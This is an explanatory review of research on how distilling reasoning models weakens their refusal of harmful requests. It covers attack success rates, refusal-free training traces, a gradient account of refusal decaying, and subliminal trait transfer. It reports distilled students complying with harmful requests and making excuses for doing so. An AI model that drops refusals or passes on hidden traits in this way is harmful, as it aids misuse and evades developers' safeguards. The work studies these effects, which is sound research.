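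Some of the measured gap could also come from differences in system prompts, the standing instructions placed before the user's message. Yong and Bach used the system prompt and sampling settings that each developer recommended, which is close to how many people would run the models. But this means the student and its starting model may have received different instructions.

Giving both models the same system prompt may not fully solve the problem either. Yong and Bach observed that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responded better to system prompts than s1.1-7B, the student trained from it. An instruction to avoid harmful content could therefore help the starting model more than the student. That difference would be useful for a developer to know, but it is distinct from a difference in how often the models refuse without instructions.

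### Refusing less and causing more harm

Refusals and harmful replies both fell on the discrimination questions that Zhang and colleagues used, as they did in the Chinese-language results. DeepSeek's 7B student rejected 23.86% of the questions, compared with 32.99% for its chat sibling, and 2.54% of the student's replies were harmful, compared with 9.64% of the sibling's.

The result can also depend on whether the judge is told to score harm or refusal. Yong and Bach told GPT-5 to ignore how willing the model seemed and score only the content of its answer, so a reply that agrees to help but offers nothing useful should score 1. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether a reply was a refusal, so the same reply could count against the student in their study.

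An ASR based on harmful content should therefore usually be lower than the share of requests a model doesn't refuse. The two studies of s1.1-32B show the reverse. Zhao and colleagues found that it refused 49.38% of StrongREJECT requests, so at most 50.62% of its replies could have been harmful by their count. Yong and Bach reported an ASR of 60% or more on the same benchmark for all nine of their reasoning models, including s1.1-32B. The difference may come from the judge, the cut-off, the sampling settings or the 500-token limit, but neither study tested these one at a time.

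### A partial replication

Zhu and colleagues provide a useful check because they trained several students from known chat models and reported the cases where safety did not get worse. In their main experiments, they trained the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on the first 10,000 examples from AM-DeepSeek, an open collection of reasoning traces. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights.

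About 55% of the examples involved mathematics and 31% involved code, with some overlap. The traces averaged 2,408 tokens. A keyword search for unsafe content flagged 146 examples, but nearly all of them mentioned the poison ricin in ordinary scientific reasoning.

The researchers tested the models on 300 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark, and GPT-4o-mini scored only the final answers. After training, harmful answers rose from 10.00% to 20.33% for the 3B model and from 13.33% to 25.33% for the 7B model.

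With 300 requests, the exact size of the increase is uncertain. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is:

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of harmful answers before and after training, and n is the number of requests. For the 7B model:

SE = √[(0.1333 × 0.8667)/300 + (0.2533 × 0.7467)/300] ≈ 0.032

The difference is 12.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 18 points. For the 3B model, the interval is about 5 to 16 points. Chance variation between requests is therefore unlikely to explain either increase, but the true effect could be about 50% smaller or larger than the measured one.

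The samples weren't independent, because both models answered the same 300 requests. If the models tend to fail on the same requests, a calculation that pairs their answers will give a narrower range.

The range also leaves out other sources of error. Zhu and colleagues repeated GPT-4o-mini's judgements five times for three of their trained models. The harmful rate varied by at most 1.3 points, so random variation in the judge was small. But they trained each of the two main students with a single random seed, which sets the random choices made during training, and another seed could have produced a different result. When they later changed the strength of a safety penalty added to the 3B model's training, the harmful rate varied between 7.7% and 18.0% with no clear pattern. This suggests that training may add several points of uncertainty.

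Accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, also fell after training, by 11.2 points for the 3B model and 3.1 points for the 7B model. Some of this drop may be due to the test format. The models had only 16 tokens to give the number of the correct option, and a missing answer counted as wrong, so a student that had learned to think first could run out of tokens before answering.

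### Cases where the result did not replicate

Zhu and colleagues use the term reasoning-induced misalignment only when safety gets worse while reasoning holds steady or improves. The 3B and 7B students met this definition, although their reasoning barely changed. The other five training runs did not meet it. All the starting models were chat models, and the table shows each model's scores before and after training. GPQA is a test of graduate-level science.

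| Starting model and data | Harmful answers, HEx-PHI | SafetyBench | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, AM-DeepSeek | 10.00% → 20.33% | 69.11% → 57.93% | 29.69% → 28.57% | 4.2% → 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AM-DeepSeek | 13.33% → 25.33% | 79.50% → 76.45% | 33.26% → 35.71% | 10.4% → 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MetaMathQA | 10.00% → 12.67% | 69.11% → 66.59% | 29.69% → 24.78% | 4.2% → 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B, AM-DeepSeek | 12.67% → 5.00% | 71.05% → 63.06% | 28.79% → 28.79% | 11.7% → 6.3% |
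| Ministral 3 3B, AM-DeepSeek | 34.00% → 30.67% | 68.47% → 35.84% | 41.52% → 18.97% | 26.3% → 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AM-DeepSeek, run 1 | 7.00% → 6.33% | 82.94% → 82.66% | 38.39% → 46.65% | 13.3% → 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AM-DeepSeek, run 2 | 7.00% → 4.67% | 82.94% → 83.24% | 38.39% → 44.20% | 13.3% → 23.3% |

The 14B model is the clearest case of a student that kept its safety. It gave slightly fewer harmful answers after both runs, its SafetyBench score hardly changed, and its GPQA score rose by 6 to 8 points.

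After training, Gemma gave fewer than half as many harmful answers, a drop that sampling error does not easily explain. However, its SafetyBench score fell by 8 points and its AIME score nearly halved. The definition excludes Gemma because its reasoning got worse, but it would also be a poor example of lost refusal because it gave fewer harmful answers.

Ministral also gave no more harmful answers than before, but this is weak evidence that it kept its ability to refuse. Its GPQA score fell below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. A model this badly damaged may also be less able to answer harmful requests.

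The MetaMathQA student's safety fell slightly on both measures, but it did not meet the definition because its reasoning also fell. It was the only one of the five with this combination of results. It gave eight more harmful answers out of 300, which could easily be chance. MetaMathQA contains step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, but the examples in this experiment had no tags marking a separate chain of thought.

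The definition suits a study of how better reasoning might harm safety, but it is less useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model. A student that lost both its refusals and its reasoning ability would not meet the definition, even though it would be worse to release. None of the five runs had a large increase in harmful answers, so the definition did not exclude a serious loss of refusals here.

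These experiments also don't isolate the effect of model family. Zhu and colleagues trained Gemma and Ministral on 24,337 examples but the two smaller Qwen models on 10,000. The first 14B run used 24,000 examples and a higher learning rate than the second, which used 10,000 examples and made more passes through them.

How often a student writes a tagged chain of thought may matter more than its size or family. After training, the 3B model wrote one for 46% of the HEx-PHI requests and the 7B model for 60%. The 14B model had trained on thousands of tagged traces, but it did so only once in 300 requests and never on the mathematics and science tests.

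For the smaller students, nearly all the harmful answers came after a chain of thought:

| Student | Harmful when it thought first | Harmful when it answered directly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.7% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2% | 4.2% |

This fits the results Zhao and colleagues got by removing the chain of thought. But the comparison in the table isn't an experiment, because the students may have answered directly when a request was easy to refuse. The comparison still offers a plausible reason why the 14B model stayed safe. It's also possible that something in the training or test setup kept that model from learning to reason before answering, in which case we can learn little from it about larger reasoning models.

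### Model size, amount of data and trace style

Safety does not consistently rise or fall with student size. Yong and Bach found high ASRs in models with between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters, but these models differed in more than size. The training method for the smallest is unknown, and some of the others were trained with RL alone. The three s1.1 students are a better test because they were built from the same family of chat models and used the same training collection. All three had ASRs of at least 60%.

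The 14B student in that group started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the same model that stayed safe in both runs by Zhu and colleagues, so 14 billion parameters are not enough to protect a model. Yong and Bach gave every model a fixed 500 tokens of thinking, whereas the 14B student trained by Zhu and colleagues could answer directly and almost always did. That could account for much of the difference in safety, along with the different traces and scoring.

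Zhao and colleagues found a slightly smaller loss in the larger OpenThinker model, 49 points at 32B compared with 58 at 7B. Li and colleagues found no consistent relationship between size and safety across their 32 open models, although in most families the larger models were easier to attack. Their ranking used the most successful attack in each test, so it doesn't show how size affects answers to plain requests. The largest of DeepSeek's students is also the only one that started from a chat model, so the effect of size is hard to separate from that of the starting model.

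A small amount of training data can weaken refusal. Yong and Bach measured an ASR of 80.2% for s1.1-7B, which was trained on the s1.1 collection of about 1,000 examples, compared with below 5% for its starting model. Zhao and colleagues found that s1.1-32B lost nearly as much refusal as OpenThinker-32B, which started from the same chat model but was trained on the much larger OpenThoughts collection.

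More training data does not always mean a larger loss of refusal. DeepSeek's 70B student trained on about 800,000 samples, but its refusal rate fell far less than that of the students trained on open data. None of these comparisons changes only the number of examples.

Limited evidence suggests that the style of the training traces may affect safety. Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful answers to 20.33% of requests after training on AM-DeepSeek and 12.67% after training on MetaMathQA. Both runs used 10,000 examples, but only the AM-DeepSeek examples had a marked chain of thought before each answer. The two collections also differ in their problems, sources and possibly solution length, and Zhu and colleagues caution that the experiment can't separate these factors.

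## Did the training traces contain any refusals?

The reasoning traces probably contained very few refusals, possibly none. That could explain why a student trained from a pretrained-only model never learns to refuse, but not why a chat model that already refuses would stop.

Florian Arthur, the data scientist who pointed to the earlier R1 checkpoint, gave this explanation in LeMagIT's *DeepSeek-R1*. He said a developer can ask the teacher for examples of mathematics and programming, but unless the developer also generates examples of how to avoid toxic, dangerous or sensitive content, the student has none to learn from. Arthur was discussing politically sensitive questions, and he was reasoning from DeepSeek's recipe rather than the data, so his explanation needs to be checked against the datasets.

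### DeepSeek's 800,000 samples

The roughly 600,000 reasoning samples are the easier part to judge because DeepSeek kept a trace only if its answer was correct. This filter was meant to ensure accuracy, but it also removes refusals. If the checkpoint had refused to solve an algebra problem, DeepSeek would have discarded the reply for lacking a correct answer.

Any refusals are therefore much more likely to be among the 200,000 or so other samples. Besides general tasks such as writing and translation, DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, mentions program repair, web development and "self-cognition", which presumably means questions about the model itself. It lists questions about harmlessness as a category in the RL data but not in the fine-tuning data. This suggests that the fine-tuning data had no large category of this kind, although DeepSeek may simply have described the RL data more fully.

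There is also a reason to expect some refusals. DeepSeek reused some of the fine-tuning data from DeepSeek-V3, a chat model that declines some harmful requests. If V3 learned to decline them from example refusals, the reused data may include some of those examples. The paper doesn't identify which parts DeepSeek reused.

DeepSeek describes the chains of thought that V3 wrote for some of the general samples. It wanted V3 to begin each one by working out who the user is and what they need, including needs they haven't stated. Human annotators then checked the results for accuracy. The description includes no step for considering whether a request is harmful. In the one writing example DeepSeek printed, the chain of thought opens with "Okay, I need to help the user write a short poem".

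Even a small number of general samples can affect how a model behaves in conversation. After training on the full collection, DeepSeek-V3-Base scored 62.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general chat quality, compared with 55.8% for the checkpoint that wrote the reasoning traces. DeepSeek credits the improvement partly to the non-reasoning samples, which made up a small share of the training tokens. A few thousand refusals among those samples could also have had a noticeable effect.

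The published description doesn't give enough information to count refusals in the training traces. DeepSeek added detail about its training data in response to peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek's paper announces a public release of the fine-tuning data, but has "xxx" where the address should be, and notes that reviewers received the data as an attachment.

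Outside assessments also found the disclosure incomplete. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave DeepSeek no credit for disclosing how it acquired its data, partly because the company hadn't fully explained what data it used to turn V3 into R1. The European Open Source AI Index's entry on *DeepSeek-R1* lists the post-training data as "not specified or documented". That is too harsh, since DeepSeek published sample counts and average lengths by subject, but it fairly describes what outsiders know about refusals in the data.

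DeepSeek says it filters out hate speech, pornography and violence. Stanford CRFM treats this as a description of pretraining. Applying the same filter to the distillation data wouldn't have added any refusals and might have removed some, because an example of a refusal usually includes the harmful request.

### Audits of the open collections

Researchers can search the open collections directly, but the two searches described here were looking for something other than refusals.

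Zhu and colleagues examined the 10,000 AM-DeepSeek examples they used for training. Keywords for mathematics matched 55.0% of the examples, and keywords for code matched 31.4%. Since 20.5% matched both lists, about 66% matched at least one. A third category, general reasoning, holds 34.2%, almost exactly the remaining share, so it may simply consist of the examples that matched neither list. If so, the label gives little information about what those 3,416 examples contain, and a refusal would most likely be among them.

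The search for harmful content flagged only 1.5% of the examples, nearly all for the word "ricin". Some of these could be false alarms if the search also matched parts of words, since "pricing" contains "ricin". Either way, the search found no sign of a substantial set of harmful requests.

This makes refusals unlikely but doesn't rule them out. A harmful request can avoid every word on a list, and a short refusal such as "I can't help with that" contains no harmful words. A better audit would search for common refusal phrases and then have people or a judge model read a random sample of the general examples.

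The sample would need to be fairly large, because small numbers of refusals may matter. Yong and Bach restored refusal in one student with as few as 50 safety examples. If an auditor reads *n* random examples and finds no refusals, the true share could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For example, if the auditor read 300 of the 10,000 AM-DeepSeek examples and found no refusals, the full set could still contain up to about 100.

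Student models trained on s1.1, a collection of roughly 1,000 science and puzzle examples, often made excuses for answering harmful requests. Yong and Bach searched the collection to see whether the models had copied these excuses from it. They found none of the words and phrases common in the excuses, including "maybe the user", "fiction", "hypothetical", "education" and "curious".

The absence of "maybe the user" from the traces is good evidence that the students didn't learn these excuses word for word from the teacher, but weaker evidence that the traces contain no refusals. Reasoning about whether to refuse would often include why the user was asking, so the phrase's absence suggests that the traces contain little of it. But a teacher can also refuse without speculating about the user. There are only 1,000 examples, so someone could settle the question by reading them all.

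The evidence on whether OpenThoughts contains refusals is indirect. Yong and Bach cite the paper that introduced the collection among earlier reports that reasoning models without safety training are less safe than their starting models. The two OpenThinker students also refused fewer than half of plain harmful requests. Their low refusal rate is consistent with a collection without refusals, but it can't replace an audit, because the students might have failed to learn from refusals that were there.

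The filter argument also applies to other collections of verified traces, such as the one Hugging Face used for OpenR1. These collections should contain almost no refusals, even if the teacher would refuse harmful requests.

### What happens to refusal when no example covers it

When the training data contains no harmful requests, the SFT loss doesn't depend on whether the student refuses them, but training can still change how often it refuses.

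A short approximation shows how. Let *h* be a harmful request outside the training data and *r* a refusal. One small training step changes the log-probability of that refusal by about:

Δ log p(r | h) ≈ η E[∇log p(r | h) · ∇log p(y | x)]

Here x and y are a training prompt and its trace, E is the average over the training data, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Each ∇ is a gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises that log-probability fastest. The dot product is positive when the two directions agree and negative when they conflict. The formula describes the simplest form of gradient descent. The optimisers developers use also rescale each step, but the reasoning is similar.

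If the weight changes that teach algebra are unrelated to refusing, their average effect on refusal is zero and the model keeps refusing as before. If they point in the same direction as changes that strengthen refusal, the model becomes more likely to refuse, even when the data contains no refusals. If they point in the opposite direction, each training step makes the model a little less likely to refuse.

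Many tiny updates can add up to a large drop in refusals. Suppose a student refuses a request with a probability of 95%, and each update lowers the log-probability of refusing by 0.001. After 1,000 updates, the probability would be 0.95 × e⁻¹, or about 35%. One pass through DeepSeek's collection probably takes more than 12,000 updates. In practice the effect of each update would vary, but nothing in the loss would stop the decline.

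If the training data includes the harmful request and its refusal, one of the terms in the average is the refusal's gradient multiplied by itself. That term can never be negative, so the example always pushes the student towards refusing. The example's loss also grows as the student becomes less likely to refuse, from about 0.05 at a 95% chance of refusing to about 1.05 at 35%. Without the example, the same decline adds nothing to the total loss, so a developer watching the loss would not notice it.

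A dataset without refusals still demonstrates compliance, because every trace that passes a correctness filter shows a model carrying out a request. DeepSeek's printed examples in mathematics and code start on the task in their first sentence. A student might learn only to solve mathematics problems, or it might learn to start on whatever the user asks. If all the training requests are harmless, the loss is equally low for both. This could make the two directions in the formula conflict, although neither audit tested whether they do.

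### Students that never learned to refuse

Missing refusals in the traces best explain low refusal rates in students that started from pretrained-only models, as six of DeepSeek's seven did. If the traces don't teach such a student to refuse, it can rely only on what it picked up in pretraining, so it should refuse less often than a chat model even if distillation does no damage.

The results for DeepSeek's 8B student are harder to explain if its training data contained no refusals. In that case, it should refuse about as often as pretraining alone would make it. Yet it gave very few harmful replies in two studies, although Yong and Bach measured a high attack success rate.

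If the low figures are closer to the truth, DeepSeek's general samples may have contained refusals, unless Llama's pretraining data was enough to explain them. Researchers could test this by training the same pretrained-only Llama model twice, once on reasoning traces alone and once with general samples added. If they couldn't get DeepSeek's general samples, they would need substitutes.

### Chat models that stop refusing

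A student that starts from a chat model can already refuse. Missing examples explain why training did nothing to protect that behaviour, but not what weakened it. DeepSeek's paper warns that further fine-tuning could compromise a public model's safety protections. Most fine-tuning data contain no refusals, so if their absence were enough to cause a large drop in refusals, nearly every chat model fine-tuned on an ordinary task should stop refusing.

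Zhu and colleagues trained chat models on AM-DeepSeek, which has few refusals or none. The 3B and 7B Qwen models became less safe, but the 14B Qwen model and Gemma gave fewer harmful answers than before. The lack of refusals can't explain these differences, since it was common to all the runs.

MetaMathQA's mathematics solutions are also unlikely to contain refusals, but training on them raised the 3B model's harmful answers far less than training on AM-DeepSeek did. Something about the AM-DeepSeek traces besides the lack of refusals therefore probably mattered.

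DeepSeek's 70B student kept far more of its refusals than the students trained on open data, and refusals in DeepSeek's general samples may have protected it. But DeepSeek also trained it with an initial learning rate of 0.00002, the lowest among its six original students and a fifth of the smallest student's rate. In the formula above, a lower learning rate means that each update changes refusal less. The 70B student also differs in size and model family, so its results can't show whether its training data contained refusals.

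Yong and Bach needed only 50 safety examples to restore refusal, but this does not prove that the absence of such examples caused the problem. The examples could work just as well whether the chat model had lost the ability to refuse or had kept it but stopped refusing, because in both cases they would make refusal more likely. Showing that missing examples caused the loss would require explaining why training on harmless traces makes a chat model less likely to refuse.

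## Do a teacher's refusals pass to the student?

A student probably doesn't learn to refuse harmful requests from a teacher's traces about other subjects, at least when the two models have different origins. It can learn from refusals in its training data, but copying a teacher's answers to harmful requests can also make it less safe.

The mathematics and code traces used to train DeepSeek's students contained few or no refusals, so the students could have picked up R1's refusals from them only indirectly. The general samples may have contained some refusals for the students to copy.

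### A finance student with a censored teacher

CTGT, a San Francisco company that studies how AI models work internally, tested the indirect route in July 2026. The teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, refuses some questions about Chinese politics and answers others in ways that favour the Chinese government. The student was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. CTGT trained the student on finance problems and then checked whether it had become evasive about China.

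*AI Model Distillation Safety*, an account of the experiment by the software vendor Penligent, describes how CTGT trained the student. The student first tried to solve a finance problem. If it made a mistake, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote a short hint at the first faulty step. The student continued from the hint, and CTGT trained it on roughly the next 100 tokens of its own text. For comparison, CTGT trained a version of GPT-OSS-120B that wrote its own hints.

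To measure evasiveness, CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and one about a similar subject elsewhere. One pair, for example, covered the Great Leap Forward famine and the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four AI judges scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how fully it dealt with the facts, and CTGT subtracted the score from 100 to get an avoidance score. The gap between a pair's two avoidance scores measures how much more evasive a model is about China than about the similar subject.

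The teacher's gap was 45.45 points. Penligent reports that GPT-OSS-120B had a gap of 0.43 points before training, 0.26 after learning from its own hints and −1.39 after learning from DeepSeek's. CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla (cgorlla), wrote in *Show HN* that every student stayed within one point of its starting model, which doesn't quite match the 1.8-point change in Penligent's figures. Even a 1.8-point change is tiny compared with the teacher's gap, and it was in the opposite direction.

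The avoidance score combines refusals with distorted and incomplete answers, so it doesn't measure refusal alone. Semafor also reports that CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not test requests that trigger general safety rules. A student that doesn't inherit its teacher's political censorship could still respond differently to a request for malware after distillation.

The student also saw very little of the teacher's writing. CTGT's method used 176 examples of the student's own corrected reasoning, and DeepSeek V4 Flash contributed only hints. DeepSeek's students trained on about 800,000 samples, most of them complete traces. GPT-OSS-120B is also much larger than the models developers usually distil, and a small student might respond differently.

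CTGT published its test prompts, code, and the weights of a 20-billion-parameter finance model. Visitors to a website it offered can question the 120B students but not examine their weights. CTGT also sells distilled models, so it benefits if customers believe distillation is safe. According to Semafor, the models it sells do not use Chinese models.

### How a trait can pass through unrelated data

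A trait can sometimes pass from teacher to student through data with no mention of it, an effect Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. So the lack of Chinese politics in the finance data does not make Gorlla's result self-evident, as some readers of the post said it did.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the researchers' method. They gave a teacher a trait through an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats", had it continue number sequences such as 845, 778, 982, and trained a student on the results. The data never mentioned cats, but the student sometimes acquired the preference. When asked for its favourite animal, it might reply, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

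The researchers filtered the data to leave only correctly formatted numbers and separators. According to Penligent, traits also passed through computer code and mathematical reasoning traces in similar experiments. The effect is therefore relevant to reasoning distillation, where a developer might assume that checked mathematics can't pass on traits.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models when they fine-tuned them through OpenAI's service. They also found it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and another team later found it in the 4B version of Gemma 3. It did not appear reliably when the teacher and student came from different base models.

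A short calculation shows why a shared initialisation could matter. Suppose the teacher and student begin with identical parameters, and the teacher then acquires a trait through a small parameter change *d*. The student trains to match the teacher's numerical outputs on some set of inputs, which can be about any subject.

For a small change, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about J*d*, where J is a matrix showing how each output responds to each parameter. If training reduces half the squared difference between the outputs, one step of gradient descent changes the student's parameters by:

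s = η E[JᵀJ] d

Here η is the learning rate and E is the average over the inputs. Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether the student moves in the same direction as the teacher did, take the dot product of the two changes:

d · s = η E[‖Jd‖²]

The right-hand side is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the inputs are about, unless the teacher's change has no effect on these outputs. This could also give the student the trait, although the calculation doesn't show how strongly.

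The argument fails if the student starts from a different model. Parameters at the same position in the two models can then have unrelated functions, and the models may not even have the same number of parameters. The student can still learn to match the teacher's outputs, but not necessarily through a similar internal change.

The calculation is also simpler than most real training. Language models usually learn from sampled text rather than the teacher's full numerical outputs, and in the cat example the teacher's trait came from an instruction rather than a change to its parameters. Penligent describes a 2026 proposal that such an instruction shifts the teacher's internal activations in a consistent direction, and that training on the teacher's text reproduces this shift in the student.

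Even between related models, the effect may be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, which trains only a few added weights. Penligent describes 2026 experiments on open models in which the effect disappeared when researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the size of the LoRA update and on whether training and testing used the same instructions or chat format.

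### What this predicts for R1's students

DeepSeek built R1 from its own DeepSeek-V3-Base, while R1's students started from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models. Because teacher and student did not share an initialisation, the theory of subliminal learning predicts that R1's mathematics traces would pass on little of its behaviour on harmful requests, whether good or bad.

If that is right, adding the final safety stage before R1 wrote the traces would have made little difference to students trained only on mathematics and code, because they would still have lacked examples of what R1 refused. R1's own unsafe answers would also poorly explain why some chat models refused less after training on R1's mathematics.

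DeepSeek's students answered questions about modern Chinese history that R1 avoided. Florian Arthur attributed this to the earlier R1 checkpoint, but the different starting models could also explain it, since even a censored teacher might not have passed on its censorship through mathematics. The students' answers alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

CTGT plans to test a Chinese teacher with a student from a Chinese model family such as Qwen. Gorlla expects transfer to be more likely in that case, but two Chinese models do not necessarily share an initialisation. A Qwen student might also already avoid political questions, so the researchers would need to measure that before training.

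For a more direct test, researchers could train one copy of a chat model to refuse harmful requests more often and another copy to refuse them less often, then have both write correct solutions to the same mathematics problems. They would then train a new copy of the original model and a model from another family on each set of solutions. If the solutions passed on the teacher's tendency to refuse, the students' refusal rates should differ according to which teacher wrote their solutions, and the difference should be larger for the copies of the original model.

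### Training on answers to harmful requests

Training a student on its teacher's answers to harmful requests can make the student less safe, even when the aim is to teach it to refuse. This happened to several students in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

The teacher was OpenAI's o1-mini, chosen because it resisted harmful requests better than the student models did. It answered 28,190 prompts in ten languages from XSafety, a collection covering 14 kinds of safety problem, and its replies became the training examples. The examples contained only final answers, so the students were not trained on its reasoning about the requests.

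The three main students were chat models that already refused most harmful requests. The researchers used LoRA to train about 0.5% of each student's parameters over two passes through the data. They tested the students on 3,150 prompts from MultiJail, a separate collection in ten languages. GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe or invalid (irrelevant or incoherent).

On this test, o1-mini had an ASR of 3.1%. The table gives the ASRs before and after training for the students, including three larger models that the researchers tested later. The last column shows the results when they used only o1-mini's plain refusals.

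| Student | Before | After training on all answers | After training on plain refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 3.2% | 11.6% | Not reported |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | 4.8% | 11.6% | Not reported |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 7.7% | Not reported |

The paper's conclusion that every student became less safe is too strong. The researchers repeated the Llama-3-8B training and got attack success rates of 13.94%, 11.90%, 11.68% and 11.97%. These average 12.4% (the paper reports 12.73%), almost the same as before training. The rise for Qwen3-14B was about 27 answers out of 3,150, which could also be chance.

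The damage to Gemma-2-2B is much clearer. Its ASR averaged 19.7% over five runs and never fell below 18.8%. Qwen3-8B averaged 8.6%, with little variation between runs. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA gave an ASR of 19.8%, so LoRA was not the cause.

### Why the students became less safe

Another AI model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, classed 57.2% of the o1-mini answers used for training as plain refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" answers, which discuss a sensitive subject in some depth without being unsafe. The other 9.7% fitted neither description.

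Zhang, Liu and colleagues suspect that the boundary answers caused much of the harm. Their example is a question about whether Hitler had some good ideas. The teacher mentioned policies that some people might view favourably but condemned the regime as a whole. After training, Gemma-2-2B began in the same balanced tone, then listed themes in Hitler's ideology that had appealed to some Germans, including antisemitism.

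The results with plain refusals support this explanation, but they don't isolate the effect of the boundary answers. Keeping only plain refusals also removed the 2,734 answers that fitted neither class, some of which may have complied with harmful requests, and cut the training set by more than 40%. Removing the boundary answers and the unclassified answers separately would show which group mattered.

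A second explanation is that the students copied and magnified the teacher's mistakes. The researchers trained them on o1-mini's answers without removing unsafe ones. If o1-mini failed on XSafety as often as it did on MultiJail, the training data contained about 870 unsafe answers. That could be enough to matter, given how few safety examples Yong and Bach needed to restore refusal. But the actual number is unknown, because failure rates vary between prompt collections.

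The researchers consider catastrophic forgetting the most important cause. This is the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on a new, narrow task. As evidence, they cite lower scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B fell from 70.43% to 62.62%, Gemma-2-2B from 60.58% to 52.99%, and Qwen3-8B from 92.12% to 87.49%.

However, the students trained only on plain refusals lost about as much mathematical ability, with Llama scoring 61.49%, Gemma 55.34% and Qwen 87.72%. Llama and Qwen still gave fewer unsafe answers than before training, so a model can lose mathematical ability without becoming less safe. The content of the safety examples seems to matter more than the researchers' ranking of causes suggests.

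Some of the rise in Qwen3-8B's ASR may come from better language skills, since a model that can't answer coherently in a language gives few harmful answers even when it doesn't refuse. Before training, 87% of Qwen3-8B's answers in Swahili were invalid. After training, its share of invalid answers in Swahili and Javanese fell by about 10 points, and its share of unsafe answers rose correspondingly. Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, the three languages with the least training data available, account for about 1.8 points of the 2.6-point overall rise in ASR.

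This explanation doesn't work as well for Gemma-2-2B. Its ASR also rose by 14 points across Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, languages in which the researchers expected models to be more capable. They compared the fine-tuned students only with the original ones, so it isn't clear how much of Gemma's loss of safety any fine-tuning would have caused. Training another copy on the same amount of harmless conversation would help answer that.

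### Did the students learn the wording without the judgement?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that o1-mini's refusals come from a complex internal process that a student can't learn just by imitating the final answers. The teacher's reasoning may have covered what the user wanted and how an answer could cause harm, but the training example contains only the final answer.

One test prompt was a question in Korean about sending anthrax by post. The teacher refused directly. The Llama-3-8B student gave precautions for handling the material, followed by warnings about expertise and the law. It had adopted the cautious tone of a safety notice but did not refuse.

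This supports the idea that the student had learned wording without judgement, but a single answer can't establish that. Korean was also absent from the training data, as were five of the other nine test languages. The student may have applied good judgement in some languages and failed to carry it over to Korean.

The plain-refusal experiment suggests that students can learn more than the exact wording of their examples. After Llama-3-8B was trained on plain refusals, its attack success rate (ASR) fell by more than half on a different set of prompts. But it could have learned to refuse anything that mentioned a dangerous subject. The researchers measured harmful answers and mathematics performance but not over-refusal, so their results don't show whether the model's judgement improved or it just became more cautious.

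Pairs of similar requests could show whether a student has learned the teacher's judgement or only surface features of its refusals. For example, a test might ask how to poison a neighbour's dog and how to keep a dog from being poisoned. A student with good judgement would refuse only the first. A student that reacted mainly to the word "poison" would tend to refuse both, and one that had learned only a cautious tone might answer both with warnings.

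Zhang, Liu and colleagues cite an anonymous paper under review that found training on a teacher's token probabilities reduced safety even more than training on its chosen words alone, although the probabilities carry more information about the teacher's decision. A written chain of thought might work better because it can state the reason for a refusal, but the student would also learn any flaws in that reasoning, and some safety traces written by R1 contain such flaws.

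### Why capability can transfer without safeguards

The teacher's reasoning can also make a student more capable in dangerous subjects. OpenAI published evidence for this in November 2026 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which discusses the unauthorised use of a model's outputs to train a competing model.

In an internal study, OpenAI trained two copies of the same student on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy saw the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other saw what an ordinary user sees, including summaries of the reasoning. After supervised fine-tuning, the copy trained on the exact reasoning usually performed better, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, a Spanish news report.

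The advantage became less consistent after further training. OKDIARIO reports that the student with the exact reasoning then led only with the largest amount of computing tested, and did worse than the other student when both had less computing. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes the further training as reinforcement learning and reports that the advantage persisted "at higher inference budgets", meaning when the student could use more computing to answer. The study therefore supports a benefit from exact reasoning under some conditions, but does not establish that summaries generally transfer less capability.

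It also compared skill rather than willingness to refuse. The argument that safeguards fail to transfer depends more on how developers collect training data. Suppose a teacher helps one user find and repair a security flaw but refuses to help another user attack a company through the same flaw. A developer collecting successful solutions would keep the repair and discard the refusal. The student would learn how to find the flaw, which is useful for both tasks, without seeing the request that the teacher refused.

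Some safeguards can't pass to the student because they are outside the teacher's weights. OpenAI uses separate classifiers to check what users send and what the model produces, and it investigates suspicious accounts. A student that copied the model's behaviour perfectly would still lack these protections if someone ran it on their own computer.

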